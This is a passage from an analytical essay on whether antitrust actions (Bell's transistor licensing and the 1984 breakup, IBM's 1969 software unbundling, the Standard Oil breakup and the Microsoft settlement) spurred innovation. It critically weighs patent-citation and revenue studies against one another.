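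The citations also spread further across technical fields. The transistor is a general purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use and that improves as they find uses for it. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 156% within their own fields and by 117% in other fields. After the 1956 decree, citations to Bell's ordinary patents rose by 30% within the same field and by only 5% in other fields, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

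The transistor may have had no close equivalent, so citations to it might have taken off in the 1950s whatever Bell did. The most-cited comparison patent covers an RCA television apparatus, and television spread to far fewer industries than the transistor. The result is also harder to interpret because the sample includes patents on other inventions. Bell filed the average patent in it around 1942, five years before the transistor existed, and one patent covers an early solar cell. The study therefore partly measures interest in Bell's semiconductor work in general. When Nagler and colleagues define transistor patents in other ways, such as by the words in their titles and abstracts, the increase ranges from about 60% to 190%.

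Their second test avoids the need for comparison patents. It takes 83 transistor patents and compares how often different groups cited the same patent, so the patent's importance is the same on both sides. Citations from outside telephony should have risen after 1952. Three other groups should have responded less:

- telephone inventors, because Bell still controlled their customers;
- IBM, RCA and General Electric, because they already exchanged patent rights with Bell;
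- Bell itself, because it had permission and know-how all along.

Compared with each of these groups, citations from outside telephony rose by an extra 0.10 to 0.29 per patent a year.

The comparison with telephone inventors is weak because they cited these patents so rarely that the study could not have detected a change even if their citations had more than doubled. Bell's researchers are a better comparison, since they had as much reason as anyone to build on a promising technology, and their citations did not rise similarly. Citations from IBM, RCA and General Electric rose somewhat, which suggests that some of the main increase came from excitement about the transistor and would have happened without the licences.

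### Who responded

Nagler and colleagues obtained the attendance lists and the list of original licensees from AT&T's archives. They could then measure the increase in citations separately for companies that had received the training and companies that had not.

| Who cited the patents | Yearly citations per comparison patent | Extra yearly citations per transistor patent | Increase | Share of all extra citations |
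|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other companies | 0.148 | 0.202 | 136% | 100% |
| Attended a symposium | 0.011 | 0.066 | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 0.137 | 0.136 | 99% | 67% |
| Original licensee | 0.004 | 0.040 | 925% | 20% |
| Not an original licensee | 0.144 | 0.162 | 113% | 80% |

Attendees responded far more strongly for their size, but they were so few that everyone else accounts for two-thirds of the total. The attendees' 612% overstates the effect of the teaching, because companies went to the symposium if they already planned to work on transistors, and Bell had some say in who came. Some of them would have advanced quickly with only a licence and the books.

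The response of non-attendees shows that attending the symposium was not necessary, but know-how may still have been necessary. They could read the cookbook, and companies that took a licence later may also have received training from Bell. Nagler and colleagues have no full list of these later licensees.

Companies with no known Bell licence of any kind before the decree made about 59% of the extra citations, which is odd if a lack of permission had held them back. A likely explanation is that many of them never made transistors. A company could buy transistors from a licensee and use them in a better radio circuit or measuring instrument of its own invention. If so, a few dozen manufacturers needed to learn Bell's methods, while many more inventors could work with transistors they bought.

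Start-ups mattered less than they did after 1956. Young and small companies and inventors made about 70% of the extra citations in the decree study but only about 30% here. Nagler and colleagues call their contribution disproportionate, but it is close to the group's share of the citations that the transistor patents would have received anyway. A smaller role for start-ups is plausible, since getting started with the technology required $25,000 and a furnace. The whole increase came from markets where the eight largest firms held less than about 60% of sales, so an open product market seems to have mattered here as well.

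### Did the price matter?

Nagler and colleagues conclude that licensing and teaching mattered more than the royalty rate, because citations did not rise any further after January 1956, when the decree made the existing transistor patents free. But this is evidence only about the cut from 2% to nothing. The earlier cut from 5% to 2% came in 1953, the first year that the study counts as "after" the licensing, so any boost it gave to invention is already part of the 136%.

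Citations to the transistor patents dropped a little after 1956, but the patents were ageing and their citations may have been falling anyway. Nagler and colleagues also try methods that do not depend on a fixed set of old patents, and these show neither a decline nor a further rise after 1956.

This is not very surprising, because the royalties were low. According to the National Research Council, a transistor cost between $5 and $45 to make in the early 1950s. A 2% royalty on one that sold for $20 was 40 cents. The advance also covered a licensee's royalties on its first $500,000 of sales at the 5% rate, or its first $1.25 million at 2%. A small licensee might never sell enough to owe Bell more than the advance, and a lower rate would then save it nothing.

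The fees Bell charged were therefore a minor obstacle. A lab that offered everyone standard terms but charged ten times as much might get a very different result, though the study did not test this. The finding fits Watzinger and colleagues' explanation of the 1956 results, that bargaining had kept small inventors away more than cost had. Bell's ordinary patents gained citations when the decree replaced negotiation with an automatic licence, but the transistor patents, which had been available on standard terms since 1952, gained no more when the fee disappeared.

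### Licences, teaching, staff and soldiers

Every licence came with training, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. The histories of individual companies suggest that a licence alone was rarely enough for those that wanted to manufacture transistors.

The Tokyo company that became Sony got its licence in 1953 or 1954, too late for the symposium. EBSCO's *Sony Develops the Pocket-Sized Transistor Radio* says it had "only the slightest understanding" of semiconductors. It wanted to make radios, which needed transistors that worked at higher frequencies than the early ones did. Western Electric did not want to share its method of growing crystals, according to Hackaday's *How Sony Mastered The Transistor* (2024), and Sony's first attempt with another method failed. In 1954 a Sony director, Kazuo Iwama, visited Western Electric's factory and sent back a report. The company history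 on Mynewsdesk credits that report with setting off the development of Sony's transistor radios. By 1957 Sony had a pocket radio that went on to sell over 1.5 million units. Even with the licence, Sony had to learn what Bell would not teach, partly by looking around the factory and partly by experiment.

Texas Instruments, then a small company, gained know-how by hiring Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, where he had invented a way to improve the performance of transistors. Pat Haggerty, a Texas Instruments executive, persuaded him to make the move. The company then developed transistors for the first American pocket radio.

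If moves like Teal's explain the jump in citations, the licences explain less of it. Nagler and colleagues check this by separating out inventors who had once patented for Bell, their co-inventors, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors. The whole increase came from inventors with no such link to Bell. That rules out the simplest explanation, that former Bell researchers filed the new patents themselves. But a former Bell researcher could also teach colleagues who then patented on their own, and the test would count many of those colleagues as unconnected to Bell.

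In remarks from 2001 that Watzinger and colleagues quote, Moore called the 1949 lawsuit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". He saw "a direct connection" between Bell's liberal licensing and the decisions of Teal and Shockley to leave. Presumably, an engineer who leaves to make transistors needs an employer that is allowed to make them. Without licences, Teal's skill would have been much less useful to Texas Instruments.

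Moore is an excellent source on what happened at Shockley's laboratory and at Fairchild, but a weaker one on why Bell licensed its semiconductor patents. In the 1998 paper, he attributes the licensing to the consent decree, which came nearly four years after the first transistor licences. His account supports the view that open licensing got the industry started, but it does not settle whether Bell would have licensed without the lawsuit.

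Military demand is harder to rule out. The National Research Council reports that the Army's Signal Corps had paid for 20% of Bell's transistor research by 1952 and was funding half of it by 1953. Citations took off at the same time. The armed forces wanted transistors for navigation, bombing and fire control, so their money would have raised citations especially from outside telephony, and the comparison with telephone inventors would wrongly count this as an effect of the licences. However, RCA and General Electric, both large electronics companies, could also compete for military work, and their citations rose much less. Military money probably explains part of the increase, but the study provides no way to estimate how much.

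Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether the licences led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or just sped up ones that were coming anyway. Jack Kilby attended Bell's course for a company called Centralab and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Somebody else would surely have thought of it eventually, though perhaps not by 1959. The concentration claim doesn't depend much on which is true, because the claim is about speed, and a field that gets the integrated circuit several years early has moved faster.

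## Separate sale of software: IBM's unbundling of 1969

In the 1960s, companies that wanted to sell programs for IBM computers struggled mainly because IBM gave its own programs away with its machines. Permission and know-how were lesser obstacles. IBM even hired some of these companies, including the Computer Usage Company, which had twenty programmers working on software for IBM's System/360 computers. In 1969, under threat of an antitrust suit, IBM began to charge for some of its programs. This was unbundling, which means selling separately products that a firm used to sell only together, so that rivals can compete for each.

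Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that fear of the suit made IBM unbundle, that unbundling helped an independent software industry emerge sooner, and that the suit then restrained IBM for years. Sceptics such as Langlois think that costs and technology would have led to much the same result without the suit.

### What came with the machine

IBM accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the market for mainframes, the large central computers of the time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007), Grad, who worked on IBM's application programs, says that the price of a machine covered a library of programs, engineers who helped plan and write the customer's own programs, and training courses. IBM had priced its machines this way since the days of punched cards, and other computer makers did the same.

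Independent companies found it hard to compete with IBM's free programs, even when their own were better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer pays $100,000 a year for a computer with IBM's filing program included. An independent company offers a rival program for $10,000 a year. Because the customer has already paid for IBM's program, the rival has to be worth $10,000 more to them than IBM's. If IBM instead charged $92,000 for the computer and $8,000 for the program, the rival would only have to be worth $2,000 more.

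Informatics, an independent software company, faced this problem in 1967 when it asked $30,000 for Mark IV, a program for managing files. Campbell-Kelly (1995) writes in *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* that the price "astounded" customers who were used to free software.

### From the 1956 decree to the end of the suit

The government had objected to IBM's ties before. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against IBM for making customers who leased its tabulating machines buy their punched cards from it. Another suit, filed in 1952, ended in a consent decree in January 1956. According to Langlois, the decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, license its current and future patents at reasonable rates, and sell enough card presses to competitors to bring its share of card production below half within seven years. Thomas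 Watson Jr., who took over as chief executive that year, did not much mind, because he thought the future lay in electronic computers.

IBM went on bundling. Grad recalls that a manager called Archie McGill proposed selling some programs in about 1967 and again in 1968. IBM turned him down both times, because charging for programs might reduce machine sales and nobody had shown that software could make a profit.

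Then the company's lawyers warned Watson that the bundle would not survive in court, and things moved quickly:

- On 6 December 1968, IBM announced that it would change how it charged for software. Five days later a competitor, Control Data, sued it for monopolisation.
- On 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration, the Justice Department filed its own suit and asked the court to break IBM up. Among other things, it objected to the single price for hardware, software and support.
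- On 23 June 1969, IBM published separate prices for 17 programs, and it also began to charge for engineering help and courses. It cut hardware prices by only 3%, which caused an outcry. The change applied to new orders at once and to existing customers from January 1970.
- On 8 January 1982, after a trial that had begun in 1975, the Reagan administration dropped the suit. The court never ordered IBM to do anything.

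IBM kept its operating systems free, arguing that customers could not use the hardware without them.

Unbundling gave independent sellers a better chance with customers, but it also made IBM's own programs less freely available. Before 1969, customers and IBM's field engineers had put programs into a common library for anyone to use. Grad says that just after the unbundling some companies took these free programs, added features and sold them, and that several of the industry's major products began this way. But when IBM began charging for a program, it also began licensing it and restricting copying.

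### Did fear of a suit cause the unbundling?

The people who worked on the unbundling say that legal pressure prompted it. Hugh Williams served with Burton Grad on the three-person software team of IBM's unbundling task force. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams says that IBM acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit" and would have waited another five years if it could. Grad told part of the story in a memoir, *A personal recollection* (2002), before his 2007 interview. His account of McGill's failed proposals is especially useful because it shows that IBM rejected the commercial case for selling software shortly before it accepted the legal one.

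Neither man made the decision, and Grad says he knew about the legal advice to Watson only from reading about it. However, Wu points out that Watson gives the same reason in his autobiography, and Langlois accepts that the lawyers' warning played a part.

On the other side, Campbell-Kelly wrote in 1995 that nobody had established IBM's motive. He cites IBM sources who blamed the rising cost of software, which grew from about a twentieth of IBM's research and development costs in 1960 to a third in 1969. He also quotes consultants to IBM's antitrust team, who found nothing in the trial records to connect the unbundling with the government's case. The lack of records is weak evidence that the two were unrelated, because a company on trial for illegal bundling has good reason not to write down that it stopped because its lawyers thought bundling was illegal. Grad thought the unbundling had hurt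 IBM in the case anyway, because it looked like an admission.

Langlois gives a better commercial explanation. By the late 1960s other companies were making equipment that plugged into IBM's computers and worked with its software. As long as the software was free, IBM had no way to charge customers who used it with a competitor's hardware. Langlois quotes the memoir of Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer, who wrote that managers wanted to unbundle "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit".

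But if this had been IBM's main reason in 1969, we would expect it to have charged for the operating systems first, since anyone who built a compatible computer needed them. Instead, IBM left them free, and according to Williams it did not even copyright them. It did not finish pricing them until the late 1970s. So Langlois's argument explains the later charges better than the ones in 1969. Campbell-Kelly notes that several other computer makers kept bundling for a few years to gain an advantage over IBM, which also suggests that unbundling was not yet good business.

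Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, argues that IBM would probably have unbundled without a suit because computer companies have bundled and unbundled products throughout their industry's history. That history is a reason to expect unbundling at some point, but it gives little indication of when. Wu and Langlois mostly disagree about how much time the threat of a suit saved. Wu concedes that separate software might have come anyway, and Langlois concedes that the threat may have sped up the change. Williams's figure of five years saved is one participant's guess.

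The 1969 suit cannot have caused IBM's decision to unbundle, because IBM announced the decision six weeks before the government filed. If antitrust was the cause, IBM was responding to the threat of a suit.

### Did the software industry take off?

The United States had hundreds of software suppliers years before IBM began pricing software separately. Steinmueller (1995), in *The U.S. Software Industry*, reports trial testimony by Lawrence Welke, who ran a company that published lists of software. Welke counted 40 to 50 major suppliers and several hundred smaller ones in 1965, and more than 2,800 in total by 1969. Nearly all of that growth came before IBM's separate prices took effect. These figures contradict the usual story that there was hardly a software industry before 1969 and a thriving one soon afterwards. Showalter and Edelson (2025) are also wrong when they write in *Captured Innovation*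 that, to their knowledge, the country had no independent software companies at the end of 1968.

But these firms mostly wrote one-off programs under contract, which earned them about $600 million in 1969. They earned only $20 million to $25 million from software products, which are programs that a company writes once and sells to many customers. If unbundling created a market, it was the market for software products.

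Steinmueller gives estimates by a trade association of computer makers, in billions of dollars:

| U.S. revenue | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software products | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| Professional services | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| Processing services | 1.2 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 19.3 |

Sales of software products grew by about 15% a year in the first five years after unbundling, then by 23% and 34% a year in the next two periods. On these figures, the fastest growth came more than ten years after IBM's decision, with the arrival of the personal computer. Processing services, in which a company ran customers' data on its own computers, had not been part of IBM's bundle. They grew by about 22% a year from 1970 to 1975, faster than software products.

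This would be fairly strong evidence against a large early effect if the 1970 figure were reliable, but it may not be. Campbell-Kelly cites another estimate of only $70 million for packaged software sales in 1970. He agrees that the industry's sales were about $1 billion in 1975. Sales either doubled in five years or grew fourteenfold, depending on the starting figure.

His totals for 1970 are also inconsistent. He puts the revenue of all American software firms below $500 million, or about 3.7% of the computer business, but also gives $650 million for contract programming alone. His later totals are about $2 billion for 1979, $10 billion for 1982 and $25 billion for 1985. The sources show that the industry was small in 1970 and grew enormously in the 1980s, but the figures for the years just after unbundling, which matter most here, are very uncertain.

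Revenue is also a poor measure of invention here. When IBM began charging for a program it used to give away, recorded software sales could go up without anybody writing anything new. In the late 1960s, customers bought less than a tenth of their software from outside and wrote most of the rest themselves. A bank that replaced its own payroll program with a packaged one added to the industry's sales without necessarily adding to the stock of useful programs.

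Evidence on particular products suggests a quicker response. A trade newsletter listed 47 software packages of all kinds in 1967. By 1972, 81 companies offered 275 packages for life insurance alone. Mark IV had sold 44 copies by late 1968 and had 170 installations by spring 1969, 300 in 1970 and 600 in 1973. Campbell-Kelly credits the unbundling with this growth, but sales rose fastest before June 1969, while IBM's programs were still free. IBM's announcement in December 1968 may have persuaded customers that free software was ending, or Mark IV's sales may have been about to rise quickly anyway.

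All this is much weaker evidence than the Bell studies provide, because there is no comparison group, such as a similar software industry in which IBM kept bundling. Campbell-Kelly and Steinmueller wrote histories, and neither estimates how large the industry would have been without the unbundling.

Other things were changing at the same time. The System/360, released in 1964, was the first large family of computers that could all run the same programs, so a software company could sell one product to many customers. Cheaper minicomputers brought in new users. Steinmueller thinks it is impossible to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of unbundling.

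Limited evidence suggests that the common system mattered a great deal. By 1976, manufacturers were selling almost six minicomputers for every mainframe, but people used minicomputers for such varied purposes that few packages suited many users. In a 1977 survey by the magazine *Datamation*, at least five respondents rated each of 192 packages that Steinmueller could match to a type of computer, and 138 of those packages were for mainframes.

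### Where competitors appeared

In 1969 IBM began charging for some kinds of program and left others free, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. In the Computer History Museum's 1985 interview, Grad and Williams describe which kinds had attracted serious competitors by then.

| Kind of program | IBM's pricing | Independent competitors by 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Databases (IMS) | separate price from the start | several successful ones |
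| Handling transactions from terminals (CICS) | separate price from the start | none with a significant share |
| Programming languages | mostly separate prices from the start | few |
| Mainframe operating systems | free at first, all priced by the late 1970s | no major company |

The database row fits Wu's argument well. Companies such as Cullinane, Cincom and Software AG built successful businesses competing with IBM's IMS. But separate prices were evidently not enough by themselves to bring in competitors. CICS also had its own price from the start, and no rival got established. Operating systems attracted no major competitor even after IBM began to charge for them.

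Williams argues that timing mattered. When a customer bought its first IBM computers, the salesman's standard proposal included an operating system, a language and usually CICS and IMS. Independent companies mostly got to pitch their products later, when the customer already had several machines and wanted to add something. On this account, IBM still had the first chance to sell software, even with a price on each program. It could also lease programs for a few hundred dollars a month, whereas independent companies needed the cash from outright sales.

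This comparison is only suggestive, since it rests on two men's memories and IBM did not choose at random which programs to charge for. IBM's database products were also weak, which would have attracted competitors whatever IBM charged.

IBM itself did well from some of the programs it priced separately. Its marketing staff would support a forecast of only about 40 licences for CICS, but Grad says IBM eventually sold about 15,000. Over time, CICS and IMS were worth billions of dollars to the company. In 1992 IBM was still the world's largest software supplier, with 32% of the market compared with Microsoft's 8%.

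IBM's work on application programs for particular industries went badly. By about 1974 the group that developed priced programs had shrunk from 400 or 500 people to around 100. Grad blames large customers, who did not want packaged applications, and IBM's internal approval process, in which other divisions cared mainly about how much hardware a program would sell. So the cut does not show that competition made software research unprofitable.

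### Did the pending suit restrain IBM?

Steinmueller is confident that the long case stopped IBM from reconsidering the unbundling during the 1970s. This is plausible, because the government was already attacking the single price and a return to it would have strengthened its case. Private suits added to the pressure. Applied Data Research, an independent software company, had sued in April 1969, and Showalter and Edelson list several more suits over the following years. But nobody in these accounts describes a plan to go back to free programs, and IBM had less reason to want one once CICS and IMS were making money.

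The suit also restrained IBM only partly. Grad recalls that he and his colleagues did not expect operating systems to stay free for even three to five years, because they had no good argument for treating them differently from other software. IBM kept them free for longer than that, and the government's case was pending the whole time.

Wu extends the argument to the personal computer. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, it used an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and did not ask for exclusive rights. Other manufacturers could therefore license the same system and sell compatible machines. In 1986 IBM turned down a chance to buy 10% of Microsoft. Wu thinks fear of antitrust law helps explain both decisions, though he admits the causal link is weaker here than for unbundling.

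There are good alternative explanations for the licence. In an interview quoted by Stapp, Bill Gates said that Microsoft insisted on keeping the right to license others and accepted a low fixed fee in return. Langlois adds that hardly anyone at IBM thought the personal computer could threaten its main business. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute IBM's later loss of control over PC standards to conflicts between its PC and mainframe divisions. The refusal in 1986 fits Wu's account better, since he cites reports that IBM worried about seeming overbearing. But the suit had ended four years earlier, so IBM would have been afraid of another one.

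A firm under suit may also hold back in ways that hurt its customers. Stapp quotes the law professor Richard Epstein, who argues that IBM strengthened its legal position by raising prices and so losing market share. Its share fell from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982, and Epstein says it cut prices again only after the case ended. If he is right, competitors' gains during the suit came partly at the expense of IBM's customers.

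## Access to customers: the Bell breakup of 1984 and the Microsoft case

After the 1956 decree, Bell's free patents led to more invention only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to Bell's control of the buyers of telephone equipment. In 1974 the Justice Department filed another antitrust suit against AT&T, and this time the company had to give up its local telephone companies.

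### How Bell kept its customers

Halfway through the trial, after Judge Greene had heard close to a hundred government witnesses, AT&T asked him to dismiss the case. He refused, and his opinion set out the government's evidence (*United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, 1981).

Some of the evidence concerned equipment that households and offices might buy. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down Bell's ban on connecting such equipment to its network, and Bell then required its users to lease a protective device from the company. The devices added to the cost, often arrived late and sometimes did not work with competitors' products. Bell had considered certifying safe equipment instead, and it never found evidence that the network needed the devices.

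For switches and other large equipment, the main buyers were Bell's own operating companies. Outside manufacturers had trouble finding out who had the authority to buy and getting the specifications a product had to meet to work with the network. If a manufacturer offered something that Western Electric did not make, AT&T officials pressed the operating companies to wait for Western to develop its own version. In one instance, Western copied the outsider's product. Managers also had to justify outside purchases in detail, but not purchases from Western.

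An operating company could pay Western more than a competitor charged and pass the difference on to its subscribers, because regulators set telephone charges to cover the company's costs plus a return on its investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor sold a switch for $1 million and Western sold a similar one for $1.2 million. Subscribers would cover the extra $200,000, and Western would keep it as profit. Managers also had a personal reason to buy from Western, since promotion often depended on a spell at AT&T's headquarters.

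Greene was describing only the government's side, as AT&T had not yet presented its own witnesses. AT&T replied that it based its purchasing decisions on sound engineering and business judgement. It settled in January 1982, so Greene never gave a verdict on the full evidence.

### What the breakup changed

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required AT&T to give up its operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. The judgment ended their supply contract with Western Electric and barred them from favouring AT&T when they bought equipment, set technical standards or gave out technical information. It also barred them from manufacturing equipment, so they had no new in-house supplier to favour.

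This decree replaced the 1956 one entirely, including the order to license patents, so any gains other companies made in the 1980s didn't come from a new round of free licences.

The operating companies quickly began to buy from other suppliers. They got 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58% in 1986, according to figures Watzinger and Schnitzer take from Pakes and Olley's *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (1996). The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Pakes and Olley also found that productivity in the industry grew faster after deregulation, mostly because capital moved to the more productive factories. Their result combines the effects of the breakup and the FCC's rule changes.

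Western may have lost some of these sales because its products were behind. Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues note in *Efficiency and Productivity* that AT&T was badly late in developing a digital switch for local exchanges. But Greene's evidence suggests that before the breakup, an operating company that wanted a digital switch would have come under pressure to wait for Western's. After the breakup, it could buy one from another supplier, and the real price of digital switches began to fall about twice as fast as before.

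### More patents, and more kinds of patent

Watzinger and Schnitzer ask whether the open market also led to more invention. They treat a technology group as affected by the breakup if Bell received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and they compare it with other groups in the same patent-office subclass. In the subclass for the transmission of digital information, one of 75 in their study, data switching networks count as affected because Bell had 22 patents there. Cryptography and Morse-code apparatus are among the comparison groups because Bell had one patent in each.

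Patenting by American inventors followed the same trend in both sets of groups until 1981. From 1982, when AT&T and the government announced the settlement, to 1990, the affected groups in an average subclass produced 14.2 more patents a year than the comparison groups' trend would predict. That is an increase of 19.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0% to 31.1%. Over all the subclasses it comes to

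14.2 × 75 = 1,065 patents a year,

or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. The interval for this total runs from about 340 to about 1,790. The count includes Bell's own patents, which declined, so other inventors more than made up for Bell's loss. The average quality of patents did not change.

Whether one compares numbers of patents or percentages matters less here than in the 1956 study, whose estimate for whole fields depended heavily on that choice. The affected groups started out only about a quarter larger than the comparison groups, and a statistical model that works in percentages gives similar results.

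Companies that had already patented before 1981 accounted for 63% of the increase, and most of those had patented in the same subclass. In 1956, by contrast, young and small inventors made most of the extra citations. Established electronics companies may already have had the skills to make telephone equipment and lacked only buyers, which would explain the difference. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that antitrust authorities could look for such companies today by checking which ones patent in a dominant firm's technologies but don't sell in its market.

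Many of the companies that took advantage of the open market were foreign. If the study counts foreign inventors' patents, Japanese inventors account for 41% of the total increase and Americans for 49%. The main estimate leaves out foreign patents because some may cover technology that companies had already developed for their home markets. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion by 1988. A government that forces a national champion to open its market should expect foreign competitors to win some of that market.

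Inventors also spread out over more technical approaches. Excluding Bell's own patents, the number of subgroups with at least one new patent rose by 8.9% relative to the comparison groups, or about two extra subgroups in a group of 25. Including Bell's patents, the rise was 7.0%.

Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell had been trying too few approaches, but part of the increase in the number of subgroups would have happened even if inventors had chosen their approaches as before, because more patents tend to fall into more subgroups. Two other measures avoid that problem. The wording of new patents became 4.8% less similar to that of earlier ones, but the interval for this estimate includes zero. New patents also cited Bell's patents about a quarter less often, which is better evidence that inventors were moving away from Bell's ideas. However, Bell was also producing fewer new patents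 for them to cite.

### Could something else explain the rise?

The FCC had been opening telephone markets to competition since 1968, so deregulation rather than the breakup might explain the increase in patenting. The early rulings do not fit the timing, because patenting in the affected groups showed no unusual growth in the 1970s. The Computer II rules for data services, which took effect in 1980, fit better. Software patents also became available in 1981, while the computer industry was growing quickly. Watzinger and Schnitzer repeat their estimate without the patents that these changes would have affected most.

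| Patents counted | Increase after the breakup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| Without software patents | 17.0% | 4.2% to 29.8% |
| Without data patents | 18.2% | 4.7% to 31.8% |
| Without either | 16.1% | 2.4% to 29.8% |

So software and data explain only a small part of the rise. But dropping these patents does not remove every effect of computing. Almost a quarter of Bell's patents from 1965 to 1974 were in the class that contains semiconductor devices, which the computer industry needed in large numbers in the 1980s. Comparing groups within the same subclass removes some of this effect, and the result does not depend on any single class.

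Changes in patent law are a weaker explanation. A new federal appeals court, created in 1982, may have made patents more valuable, but the comparison groups came under the same court. It could explain the result only if telecommunications companies responded more strongly than others. Among 78 companies that Watzinger and Schnitzer follow from 1976 to 1990, telecommunications companies other than Bell also raised their research spending from 4% of sales to about 6% around the time of the breakup, and it grew relative to spending in neighbouring industries. This suggests that they were not merely filing more patents on the same inventions.

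It is harder to rule out that innovation in telecommunications would have increased anyway, since digital switching and fibre optics were both advancing fast. Watzinger and Schnitzer show that the increase was largest in the subclasses most central to telephony, as judged by where foreign telephone companies had patented, but either the breakup or a technological boom could explain this. European inventors provide a rough check, since a worldwide boom should have raised their patenting too. Their American patents in the affected groups rose by 1.5 per subclass a year, which is too little to distinguish from no change. But the opening of the American market should also have prompted a response from European manufacturers.

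The comparison groups could bias the estimate in either direction. They include Morse-code apparatus, which had little future in the 1980s whatever happened to Bell, so the estimate may be too high. But they also include the routing of data packets, a telecommunications technology that the breakup could easily have helped, which would make the estimate too low. I am more confident that patenting rose than that it rose by 19%.

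### Standard Oil in 1911

Watzinger and Schnitzer try to show that the Bell result was not a fluke by examining the earlier breakup of Standard Oil. Standard Oil had used its pipelines and railway contracts to keep out competing refiners and drillers, much as Bell used its local networks. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34. Patenting in oil-related technologies then rose by 14.9% relative to comparison technologies, with an interval of 5.3% to 24.6%.

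The Standard Oil estimate is much weaker evidence than the Bell study. Patent records from before 1910 rarely name the company, so Watzinger and Schnitzer could not use Standard Oil's own patents to decide which technologies the breakup affected. They instead count a subclass as affected if a patent filed in it between 1931 and 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This selects subclasses where people were still inventing twenty years later, which would tend to have grown faster even without a breakup. Cars were also spreading in these years, which gave everyone in the oil business a reason to invent. The trends in affected and unaffected subclasses were similar until 1912, which supports the estimate, but it adds only a little to the case.

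### Microsoft: opening the interfaces

The American case against Microsoft ended without a breakup. The Justice Department had accused the company of using its control of Windows to hold back firms whose programs ran on it. According to Massarotto (2024), the remedies limited some of Microsoft's contracts and required it to disclose certain protocols and software interfaces that other companies' programs need to work well with Windows. Computer makers also gained the right to hide certain Windows features on new machines.

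Thatchenkery and Katila (2022), in *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, studied what happened to companies that sold programs for business servers. Windows Server had 51% of the market for server operating systems. Microsoft also sold programs that ran on it, but its share varied a lot between five kinds of program:

| Kind of program | Microsoft's share | Role in the study |
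|---|---|---|
| Databases | 16% | affected |
| Developer tools | 15% | affected |
| Network and system management | 1.6% | comparison |
| Security | under 1% | comparison |
| Application integration | 0.3% | comparison |

They reason that a restriction on Microsoft should help database companies, which had been competing with Microsoft directly, more than security companies, which hardly had. They compare the three years before the 2001 settlement with the three years after it, using 66 publicly traded companies matched on characteristics such as size and research spending.

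Companies in the affected markets filed about 70% more patents than they otherwise would have (the model's coefficient is 0.53, and *e*^0.53 ≈ 1.70). Thatchenkery and Katila estimate this at 4.2 extra patents per company a year. The gain came from companies with less than 10% of their market, whose patenting rose by about 57%, while larger ones showed no change. Oddly, the estimate for all companies together is higher than for either group alone, so its exact size probably depends on the model's other variables.

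Annual reports suggest that the companies noticed a change in Microsoft. The share of companies in the affected markets that listed Microsoft as a competitor fell from 91% before the settlement to 66% afterwards. In the comparison markets, it fell only from 66% to 60%.

Only four public companies entered any of the five markets between 2002 and 2004. The number of private companies fell between 1998 and 2004, by about 30% in the affected markets and 20% in the others. Existing companies had more patents but did not launch more products.

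Their profits also fell. Thatchenkery and Katila report that profit as a share of sales dropped by 9.1 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. The size of this drop is uncertain because the regression coefficient is −0.58, which would mean a drop of 58 points if the model measures profit as a simple ratio to sales. The companies were already losing money on average, and the period included the crash in technology shares.

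The study's main weakness is that it in effect compares two markets with three others. Anything that affected databases and developer tools but not security software, or the other way round, could be mistaken for a result of the settlement. For example, if businesses had started spending much more on security after 2001, profits in the comparison group would have risen, and database companies would seem to have done badly. Matching makes the companies more alike but can't fix this. A share of 15% or 16% is also far from Western Electric's position, so the study is more about competing with a strong rival that owned the platform than about reaching customers who had been closed off.

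### Why more invention did not mean more profit

Thatchenkery and Katila think the smaller companies had depended on Microsoft more than they realised. Microsoft had drawn attention to its markets and had given other developers useful tools, including a fast, award-winning version of the programming language Java. The government's case suggested that this version was partly an attempt to undermine Java on other systems, and Microsoft later phased it out. The fall in profits affected companies that had launched few products before the case, but not those that had launched many. This supports the idea that the weaker companies could invent things but lacked the means to turn them into products and sell them.

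Part of the fall in profits also has a simpler explanation. Companies in the affected markets spent more on research while their sales grew more slowly, which lowers profits regardless of what Microsoft does for other developers. If they were also cutting prices to compete with one another, some of the lost profit went to their customers. The study did not measure prices, so it does not show whether customers were better off.

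The 1984 breakup gave telephone manufacturers access to the operating companies, which already spent heavily on equipment and had a regulated income to pay for it. In four years, about a third of the operating companies' equipment purchases moved from Western Electric to other suppliers. The Microsoft settlement made it easier to write programs that worked with Windows, but each software company still had to find its own customers. Opening up a technology can therefore make research look worthwhile to many companies at once, even if there aren't enough sales to pay for all of it.

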